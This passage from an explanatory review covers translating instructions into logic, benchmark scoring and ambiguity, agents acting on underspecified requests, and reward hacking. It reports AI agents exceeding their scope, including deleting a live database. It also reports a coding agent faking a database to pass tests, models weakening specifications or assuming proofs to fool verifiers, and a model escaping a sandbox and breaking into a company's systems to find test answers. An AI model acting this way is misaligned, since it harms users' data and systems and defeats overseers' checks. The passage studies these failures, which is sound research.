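| Ryu and colleagues | The model | A faithful translation, according to an expert | 99.0 |

The test sentences differ as much as the scoring. Quansah and Bonnah used requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and some of their formulas have 22 levels of nesting. Lang2LTL got 2.1 percent of these right, though it scored perfectly for structure on GinSign's simpler instructions. The best large model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 15.4 percent when given five examples. The large models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better, but Quansah and Bonnah didn't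 test any.

Quansah and Bonnah also examined 100 wrong formulas that were neither contradictory nor always true. In 41 percent of them, the system had grouped the parts of the formula incorrectly. For example, it might write (p U q) → r where the reference has p U (q → r). If p and q are true at the first moment, q is false afterwards, and r is never true, the first formula is false and the second is true. Another 28 percent confused similar operators, such as the two versions of "until", only one of which requires the awaited event to happen. Only about a quarter involved the wrong atoms or a misunderstanding of what they stood for. Structure was the main problem here, although it was nearly solved on GinSign's instructions.

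Ryu and colleagues gave their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much easier task. It first rewrote an argument from a debate or news article as a list of short premises, many in the form "If A and B, then C", and did most of the interpretation in this step. It then chose its own symbols and translated these premises, rather than people's own sentences, into logic.

One of their examples shows how a correct translation can still misrepresent the author of an argument. The author argued that abortion should be allowed because, like contraception, which is allowed, it prevents the development of a potential human being. In its first attempt, the model added a premise that covered any practice with this effect. The formula matched the premise, but another model found that the premise would also apply to celibacy, which the author evidently didn't have in mind. The expert who checked the 209 translations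 compared the formulas with premises like this one, not with the original arguments.

The choice of scoring method can change a result by tens of percentage points even when the outputs stay the same. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues distinguish the definition of equivalence between a sentence and a formula from the practical check used in its place. Aruta and colleagues found that, without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 matched the reference formula symbol for symbol 21 percent of the time, but the judge model Llama-3.3-70B accepted 69 percent of its formulas as having the right meaning. With examples, Llama accepted 86 percent, while GPT-5.4 itself, acting as judge, accepted only 63 percent of the same outputs.

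The judges disagreed mostly about names. GPT-5.4 tended to reject a formula that used "patient_discharged" where the reference had "discharged". Two human experts reviewed a sample of the cases where Llama disagreed with the stricter judges. They sided with Llama 160 times and with the stricter judges 26 times, so the higher score is probably closer to the truth.

The reverse problem occurs when a test has only one reference for a sentence with several reasonable translations. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant". Let r be "there is a request", g "there is a grant", and X "in the next state". The sentence has at least three readings:

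- the grant comes in the same step: G(r → g);
- it comes in the next step: G(r → X g);
- it comes at some later step: G(r → X F g).

A single request whose only grant comes two steps later satisfies the third formula and violates the other two. A parser that chooses the third when the reference contains the second scores zero, though an engineer might have wanted either. Andresel and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully measure whether such translations are correct, because no authority determines the right answer, but they still report scores against an expected formula. On 70 requirements, a 14-billion-parameter model produced valid formulas 96 percent of the time and the expected meaning 69 percent.

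### Sentences with more than one reading

A parser can return every reading of an ambiguous sentence, or choose one without mentioning the others. In 2023 Elias Stengel-Eskin, Kyle Rawlins and Benjamin Van Durme tested the language models of the time on sentences that each had two correct translations. Some had ambiguous pronouns or scope, and others were like "She saw the man with the telescope", where either person may have the telescope. Without special instructions, the models were poor at representing both meanings and often strongly favoured one. They did much better when the examples in the prompt showed the same kind of sentence translated both ways, so they could evidently produce both readings but needed some indication that both were wanted.

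Aruta and colleagues include ambiguous sentences in their test, such as "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." This can mean that each rover can stay safe whatever the others do (the individual reading) or that the rovers can all stay safe if they coordinate (the collective reading). If two rovers can push each other into a crater, the collective reading may be true while the individual one is false. The individual reading is stronger, so a parser that returns only the collective one produces a specification that is too loose for an engineer who wanted each rover to be able to stay safe without the others' cooperation.

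The researchers call this kind of ambiguity the hardest of their five types. In this test, a translation of such a sentence counts as correct only if it includes both readings, and the prompt tells the models to give all readings. The results therefore show what models can do when told to look for several readings, an instruction an ordinary user is unlikely to give.

A list of readings can also miss the one the person meant, as Claude's lists did for some of CLEVER's problems.

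Benchmarks with a single reference answer per question give developers little reason to build systems that report ambiguity. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out that a request for "a list of customers" could correctly return names, identification numbers or both, yet most evaluation software accepts only one reference query. Since 2023, BIRD has made one exception, which allows a query to return one or both rows when two tie for first place. But a system asked for the largest state bordering Texas would normally get no credit for replying that it is New Mexico by area and Louisiana by population.

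## How well do trained models do what people meant?

A language model can act on a request without first translating it into logic. Some tests measure whether the model obeys the conditions a person stated, and others measure how well it acts on an underspecified instruction, which leaves open something the person cares about.

### Conditions a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models meet conditions stated in the prompt. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 541 prompts that each add one to three constraints to a task. The constraints come in 25 types, such as a minimum length or a required format, and a few lines of code can check each one, so nobody has to judge the response. The test is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another. LLM Reference, which tracks published scores, lists 96.8 percent as the highest in autumn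 2026, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 96.7 percent.

A high score may show only that a model has learned those 25 types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with IFBench, which adds 58 new types of constraint to real chatbot requests. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Models that did well on IFEval did much worse on IFBench, and in mid-2025 even Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. Grok 4.3 now has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3 percent.

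Neither benchmark checks whether a response does the task itself, so their checks are far too loose to specify the whole request. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. A list of random words passes the check as long as none repeats, while a usable recipe almost certainly fails. Most models wrote the recipe anyway, but models trained on such checks tended to prioritize the constraint over the recipe.

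Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark includes the task itself in the score. A model drafts a document from an outline, and each section has its own constraints. For example, the history section of an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and cover the event's origins. Programs check the word count, and another language model judges the content. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88.

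Their scores fell to 0.71 and 0.65 on tasks that had no outline and applied every constraint to the whole document. These tasks had far fewer constraints, so the number of constraints doesn't explain the fall. Some of the failures may be the judge model's mistakes, since its agreement with human judges was only 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, current models evidently satisfy most constraints that someone has written down and attached to a particular part of the work.

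### Requirements nobody wrote down

Models also meet many conditions that nobody states. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the requirements, and the researchers checked the responses against all 20.

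In 41 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. This happened in 71 percent of cases for requirements about format, such as opening with a short summary, but in only 23 percent for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that format preferences are so widespread that model developers have trained models to follow them. When requirements came from developers' own prompts, the models met 65 percent of them without being told to, so those developers had written many instructions for things the models would have done anyway.

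These figures probably understate what current models can do, because the newest model in the study, o3-mini, dates from January 2025 and guessed more requirements than the other two. However, at least one of three annotators considered each requirement important, and a particular user may want something else.

Those models' accuracy on stated requirements fell by up to 19 percent as prompts grew longer, so stating every requirement was not a complete solution. Newer models have less trouble with long prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 even on the longest and most heavily constrained outlines in Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark.

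### Guessing which branch to delete

When a chatbot guesses wrong about what a user meant, the user can usually correct it with another message. An agent, which is a model that can run commands and change files, may do something irreversible. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at PocketOS in which an agent that was reportedly working on a test version of the company's system deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

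Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks in DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting old branches of code, silencing an alert and undoing a release. Each family has 32 versions of the same instruction, which differ in three respects:

- clarity of intent, with four levels, from a fully stated action to wording with most of the context removed;
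- clarity of target, with four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects;
- possible damage, with two levels, depending on whether the instruction places the work somewhere contained or on a shared or live system.

The computer environment and the correct action stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording. After each run, a program compares the system with its state before the run. A run is a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. Otherwise, the agent may have changed the wrong target, exceeded the task's scope by doing something broader or more destructive than necessary, or both. The table gives percentages of all runs. Each agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.

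| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope | Either fault | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

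DeepSeek-v4 had more safe successes and more faults than any other agent, because it acted in 83 percent of runs and rarely asked. When agents acted, 56 to 68 percent of runs had at least one fault.

Unclear targets did the most harm. When the instruction named the target uniquely, 68 percent of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with 9 percent for the vaguest targets. Much of that drop is unavoidable once an agent decides to act, because the words "the old one" don't determine which object the user means. The mistake was acting at all, which Claude Code did on 36 percent of these instructions and DeepSeek-v4 on 81 percent.

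The agents were also almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread to other people's work (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 percent), whereas a careful engineer would hesitate more when it could spread. The kind of task did make a large difference. Agents exceeded the scope in 14 percent of runs that involved managing lists of work, but in 77 percent of those that changed infrastructure settings, where a change intended for one object can affect many others.

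These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in practice. Ji and colleagues switched off the confirmation step that many users rely on and deliberately made most of the instructions unclear. Two of the three models are small, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. But better models have not eliminated the problem. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its own agents treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized.

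### Missing goals and missing limits

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, to find out which gaps in instructions matter most. They wrote complete instructions for 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. In other versions, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as a ban on opening protected files) were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times.

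No user answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result when given complete instructions. This assumes that one question would have elicited all the missing information.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Obeyed the limits | Did both | Did both, if users had answered (estimate) |
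|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When instructions leave out a goal, the user will notice the failure because the work is unfinished. When constraints were missing instead, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but every one of those runs broke a limit that the user cared about. Someone who checked only the finished work would see nothing wrong.

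The zero is partly a result of the test design. An agent can't obey a ban that nobody mentioned unless something else in its surroundings suggests it, and the test environments contained tools that gave access to protected information. The estimate in the last column is more troubling. It barely rises when constraints are missing, because agents seldom asked whether there were any.

Skill with complete instructions did not carry over to incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked first and second when instructions were complete, but on average ranked fourth and fifth out of five when something was unclear.

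### When agents can ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. They tested agents with and without the chance to ask a simulated user, a language model that knew the original instruction. They counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 tasks with complete instructions, because the researchers had chosen tasks it could solve. It solved 47 with information removed, and 78 when it could also ask questions.

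Asking questions helped less where models could find the answer themselves. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs, and its score rose from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 percent and gained nothing, but it had already reached 79 percent without help. The code presumably contained many of the missing details. On MCP-Atlas, models solved 75 to 92 percent of tasks when background knowledge was missing, such as the meaning of a piece of jargon, compared with 31 to 37 percent when a constraint was missing.

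Whether a model asks questions at the right time is harder to measure than how often it asks. Sonnet 4.5 asked about one question per run when agents had consistently failed without the missing information and its prompt described a user who was waiting to help. It asked 0.22 questions per run when agents could reliably infer the information and the prompt described a busy executive. So the model asked more when it had better reason to, but it also asked less when the prompt suggested the user was busy. As a result, questions raised its score for partial progress by 17 points with the executive, compared with 26 points with the helpful user.

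The harness also affects how often agents ask for clarification. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model a specific tool for asking. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents asked in about 27 percent of underspecified runs with one harness and in about 9 to 11 percent with each of the other three.

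Agents ask for clarification most readily when they can see that something is missing. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led to a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to notice. Huang and colleagues' estimates for goals fit this explanation. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but they would have done better if someone had answered their questions.

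Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve results. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small model that only asked customers questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Before training, it intervened about four times per task, and the agent's success rate fell from 15.4 to 14.9 percent. After the researchers trained it with rewards for questions whose answers made the customer's true goal more probable, it intervened 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8 percent. Across five agents, the average gain was 3.7 percent.

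### Well-cited answers to a different question

A wrong guess is hardest to notice when the result looks thorough, as it does with deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began by studying what people leave out when they use one. Three junior researchers used an agent for two weeks and shared the questions they asked again because the first answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. The most common addition was the scope, such as a period or population, followed by a precise technical term and a preference about the answer.

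Wen and colleagues removed or blurred the same three kinds of information in questions from three benchmarks, then scored the answers against what the original questions asked for. On one benchmark, removing all three kinds reduced the score of the agent Tongyi-DR from 0.84 to 0.33 and that of GPT-5.4 from 0.61 to 0.22. The agents' reports answered a different question from the original, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly.

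One original question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, the agent's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Other omissions did no harm. When they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema drug, the agent still discussed severe cases and kept its perfect score.

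On the same benchmark, when the question lacked all three kinds of information, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18 percent of runs and the other two agents in about 1 percent or less. An agent that asks instead of answering presumably scores close to zero, so the scoring penalises what may be the best response. But this can explain only a small part of the losses, because in 74 to 93 percent of runs the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Runs in which the agent stated an assumption and carried on usually lost more than runs in which it gave no sign of noticing a gap, perhaps because agents tend to notice only the largest gaps.

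### The same request in other words

A formula has the same truth conditions wherever it appears, but a model's response to one part of an instruction can depend on the rest. Yang and colleagues measured how much a model's success on each requirement varied as they changed which other requirements the prompt stated. After they controlled for conflicting requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9 percentage points for an unstated requirement and 0.8 for a stated one. A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement under one prompt may therefore miss it under another, and stating the requirement makes the model's behaviour much more consistent.

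Updating a model can also change its defaults. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, the model became 48 percent less likely to write easily skimmed responses without being asked. A developer who had relied on the old default would have had to notice the change and add the requirement to the prompt.

A model can give different results from one run to the next even when the wording is identical. Huang and colleagues ran every instruction three times. On underspecified tasks, their most successful model, a version of DeepSeek V4, succeeded at least once in 40 percent of cases but all three times in only 11 percent. If two phrasings are compared only once, any difference between them may therefore be due to chance.

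### What people leave out when instructing robots

Robots are more sensitive to wording than chatbots, partly because their training covers a much narrower range of language. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks and asked them what instruction they would give another person.

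People wrote an average of 9 words for single-step tasks and 16 for tasks with three or more steps. To keep their instructions for the longer tasks short, they wrote things like "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" instead of listing each movement. They directly specified 89 percent of the actions, objects and destinations for single-step tasks, but only 27 percent for the longest tasks. The share of steps they mentioned separately fell from 100 to 21 percent.

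Xu and Wu then tested three policies on 120 simulated tasks, varying the instructions. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 38 percent of the time when the instruction spelled out everything, so missing information did not cause most of its failures. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell on the same tasks when the researchers changed one feature of the instruction.

| Change to the instruction | Success lost |
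|---|---|
| Describes things by features of the scene, as in "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
| Gives the desired result instead of the action | 4.5 |
| Groups several movements under one verb | 7.6 |
| Describes the objects only as a set, as in "all the yellow objects" | 10.4 |
| Leaves out the object and its destination | 11.1 |
| Gives only the purpose, as in "I want the objects sorted by color" | 15.2 |

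This policy lost very little performance when it had to match a description to an object, which was the weak point when Lang2LTL translated warehouse instructions into temporal logic. It had much more trouble working out the goal from a stated purpose or dividing a short instruction into steps. People leave out steps because another person can easily supply them. They leave out more steps as tasks get longer, which is also when the omissions hurt the policies' performance most.

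Fully specifying the instructions solved only part of the problem. When Xu and Wu gave the policies fully specified steps one at a time instead of all together, success rates rose for all three, in one case from 8 to 20 percent. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps raised success again, though neither change added any information to the instructions.

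## What happens when a system optimises for the specification?

A capable system can satisfy its specification extremely well and still do something the person would reject. This differs from a failure of skill, such as a robot being unable to sort objects by colour. The risk is greatest when the system searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, as in reinforcement learning. The more behaviours a search covers, the more likely it is to find one that the specification allows (in S) but the person would reject (outside I).

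### From measure to target

Suppose a family scores a cleaning robot by how much dust it collects. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a robot may dump dirt on the floor and sweep it up again. The table gives invented numbers for a robot that hasn't yet been trained on the score.

| Behaviour | How often | Dust collected (grams) | Value to the family |
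|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuums one room | 49% | 20 | 3 |
| Vacuums the whole house | 49% | 60 | 8 |
| Empties its bag on the floor and vacuums up the same dust all day | 2% | 400 | 0 |

"Collects more than 50 grams" is a good description of thorough cleaning here. The robot collects that much on 51 days in 100, and on 49 of those 51 days it vacuums the whole house.

When the score becomes a target, the robot draws up n plans at random, with the frequencies in the table, and carries out the one with the highest score. This method is best-of-n sampling. The robot will empty its bag if at least one of the n plans is to do so, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

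| Number of plans, n | Average dust collected | Average value to the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 84 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 122 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 276 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 355 | 1.1 |

Choosing among a few plans helps, because it favours the whole house over one room. With more plans to choose from, the robot usually picks the trick with the bag. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an abstract example with the same starting frequencies, in which optimisation also favours the rare bad option. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

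An inaccurate score doesn't always have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option. Such a score still ranks the options correctly, so further selection does no harm. The harm comes from errors that favour behaviour the person would reject.

### Gaps in written requirements

When a system exploits errors in its specification, researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

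Krentsel and colleagues describe a recent case where a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only a starting number and recalculated them when asked. It would have lost any real user's data. The researchers admit they hadn't thought to specify that the program must save the values users give it.

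In this case, they distinguish a "requirement gap" between what people want and what they wrote down from a "model gap" between the test conditions and the real world. Adding the missing requirement would not have been enough, because tests with predictable values couldn't detect a breach. Unpredictable values would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

A formal specification could require that if someone saves any value v under the name k and nobody changes it, a request for k returns v. A program that only recalculates a few predictable values can't satisfy that requirement. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a similar guarantee for lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof in Lean that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the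 program to make it faster, and the project accepted a change only if the proof still worked. The program now compresses a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, though some other libraries are faster.

This is a strong case for using formal specifications to limit a search. The agents can try unusual ideas without anyone inspecting each one for data loss. But the guarantee is too loose to be the whole specification. A program that returned its input uncompressed would satisfy it and be very fast, so the developers also need to measure the size of the output.

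Agents may also find gaps outside the program they are working on. In July 2026 an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the task rewarded solutions without requiring the model to work them out inside the test environment.

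### Changing the question or assuming the answer

A program verifier can provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 means the verifier accepts every program. But the model could satisfy some specifications without solving the task. In a task about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model wrote a program that returned 0. In another task, the specification included a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Tan checked the logged answers to only five tasks for these tricks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tricks.

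The verifier made no mistake in these cases. A model that can edit the file containing the specification can also make the specification easier to satisfy, by weakening a postcondition or adding a precondition that excludes difficult inputs. Or it can assume what it was meant to prove, by inserting a statement that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to block both methods in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*.

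Ma and colleagues added an audit that can override the verifier's result. One check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, ignoring differences in layout. Another searches for assumptions and other constructs that let a program skip part of a proof. The reward then ranks submissions as follows.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
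| Partial proof, original specification | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof, altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that relies on a forbidden construct | −2 or lower |

Early in training on one benchmark, 10 to 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rate fell to nearly zero. The share of held-out tasks for which that model wrote a verified program rose from 66 to 94 percent, so it had learned to solve more tasks as well as to stop cheating.

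The comparison is the stronger of the two checks because it catches any change to the specification by checking it against the original. The search for forbidden constructs catches only those on its list. In one run, the model inferred that no program could satisfy the specification, so it inserted an assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. After the audit penalised this, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. Neither check compares the original specification with what people wanted, so the program that returned 0 for the cowbell task would pass both.

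If the model writes the specification itself, there may be no original to compare it with. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model earned rewards by writing weak specifications that were trivial to verify. The remedy was an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny can check this by proving that one implies the other. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty clauses such as "ensures true". Without that rule, an empty specification that passes can score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

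### Over-optimising a reward model

The gap is harder to measure with a learned specification because asking people to judge enough responses is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

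They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the new model's responses, where π is the new model and π₀ is the original. OpenAI penalised the same quantity when it trained InstructGPT. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

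With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, with α representing the early benefit and β the damage that eventually outweighs it. Setting the slope to zero shows that R peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

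Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n curve. The gold score peaks at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. By d = 4, it has fallen back to its starting value. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would have no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then successfully tested it with up to 60,000.

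Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the proxy may continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed and equal in variance, the gold score would still rise, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

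Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. In this experiment, penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Because the gold model's choices counted as correct by definition, the results leave out the errors human judges can make when they choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

The pattern also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

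### Rules and learned checkers on the same task

Training on mathematics problems allows a more direct comparison of the two routes, because either a set of rules or a language model can check a final answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried both in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Answers that the rules accepted were correct more than 99 percent of the time, but the rules also rejected an average of 14 percent of correct answers. Such rules may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example.

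When a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected, the trained model averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 percent when the rules alone supplied the reward. After fine-tuning, the checker recognised 62 percent of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49 percent, and accepted fewer wrong ones. Yet the model trained with the fine-tuned checker averaged only 55.6 percent.

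A checker's accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to how well it will hold up when a model is trained against it, because reinforcement learning searches for unusual answers. Huang and colleagues found that some fine-tuned checkers were easier to exploit than the versions they started from. Every checker that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict could easily be fooled by patterns such as empty characters or garbled text. Checkers that gave a verdict directly were much more robust, and a model trained with one of them showed no reward hacking. All of these checkers were small models, so current ones may be harder to fool.

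### When the specification was right

A system can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct specification, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

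The reward specified what the researchers wanted in both the training levels and the new ones. But "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so training couldn't distinguish them. Rewriting the reward would not have helped, but moving the coin in a small share of the training levels did, because the two goals then earned different rewards.

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation therefore need different tests. Running the original check on new levels reveals that the CoinRun agent fails to get the coin. New inputs don't reveal the fault in the program that returned 0 for the cowbell task, because it satisfies its postcondition on every input.

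Misgeneralisation and specification gaming can combine when a language model is trained with a reward model. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from correct human choices has misgeneralised in much the same way as the CoinRun agent. A language model that then pads its answers to get a higher reward is gaming the specification. Someone who saw only the padded answers couldn't tell whether the human choices were wrong or the reward model had misgeneralised from them.

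### Which is easier to repair?

A system that finds a gap in a formula can exploit it every time, because the formula stays the same. For example, "the result is at least 0" will always admit a program that returns 0. But people can also find the faulty clause and replace it, as with the rules for British citizenship. Retraining a reward model that overvalues length can also change its other scores, and nobody can list all the model's errors in advance.

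Even visible gaps can take a lot of work to fix when there are thousands of specifications. Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that were faithful enough to their descriptions, gave away little of the solution and were not trivial. This removed bad specifications but didn't correct any. Training on the remaining tasks was also much harder, and the average reward on held-out tasks reached 0.247 before falling to 0.097.

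Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeatedly repairing a learned score might help. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by βd log k, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites experiments with a similar pattern, in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the last.

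Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task with an exact checker and seven flawed ones, including a language model acting as judge. By auditing a flawed checker and running a short trial, they could predict what kind of reward hacking full training would produce, but they couldn't reliably predict how much damage it would do. Most everyday requests also have no exact checker to reveal a flawed checker's errors.

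None of these studies repairs the same fault by both routes, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that a formula is easier to correct once someone has found the gap, and Ma and colleagues' audit shows that a single repair can protect thousands of tasks. Finding the gap is a separate problem. Krentsel and colleagues could fix the database's requirements by adding a sentence and a benchmark of unpredictable values, but only after someone noticed that the program wasn't storing anything.

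## Who can check that a specification matches the intent?

Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what its user wants. Suppose two people type "remove duplicates" for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. One wants 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other wants 1, 3, 4. If a checker has only those words and a formula that matches one of these intents, it must give both people the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

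The user knows which outcome is right but may not be able to read the specification. As Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, a user who can't program also can't tell whether a program is acceptable. Software can help by putting the specification into a form the user can judge and by finding errors that would be errors however the request is interpreted.

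### Reading the formula

The most direct check is for the user to read the formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, the language of the robot's nursery rule. Two of the team had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The participants were students who had taken lectures on the logic and researchers who had used it. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

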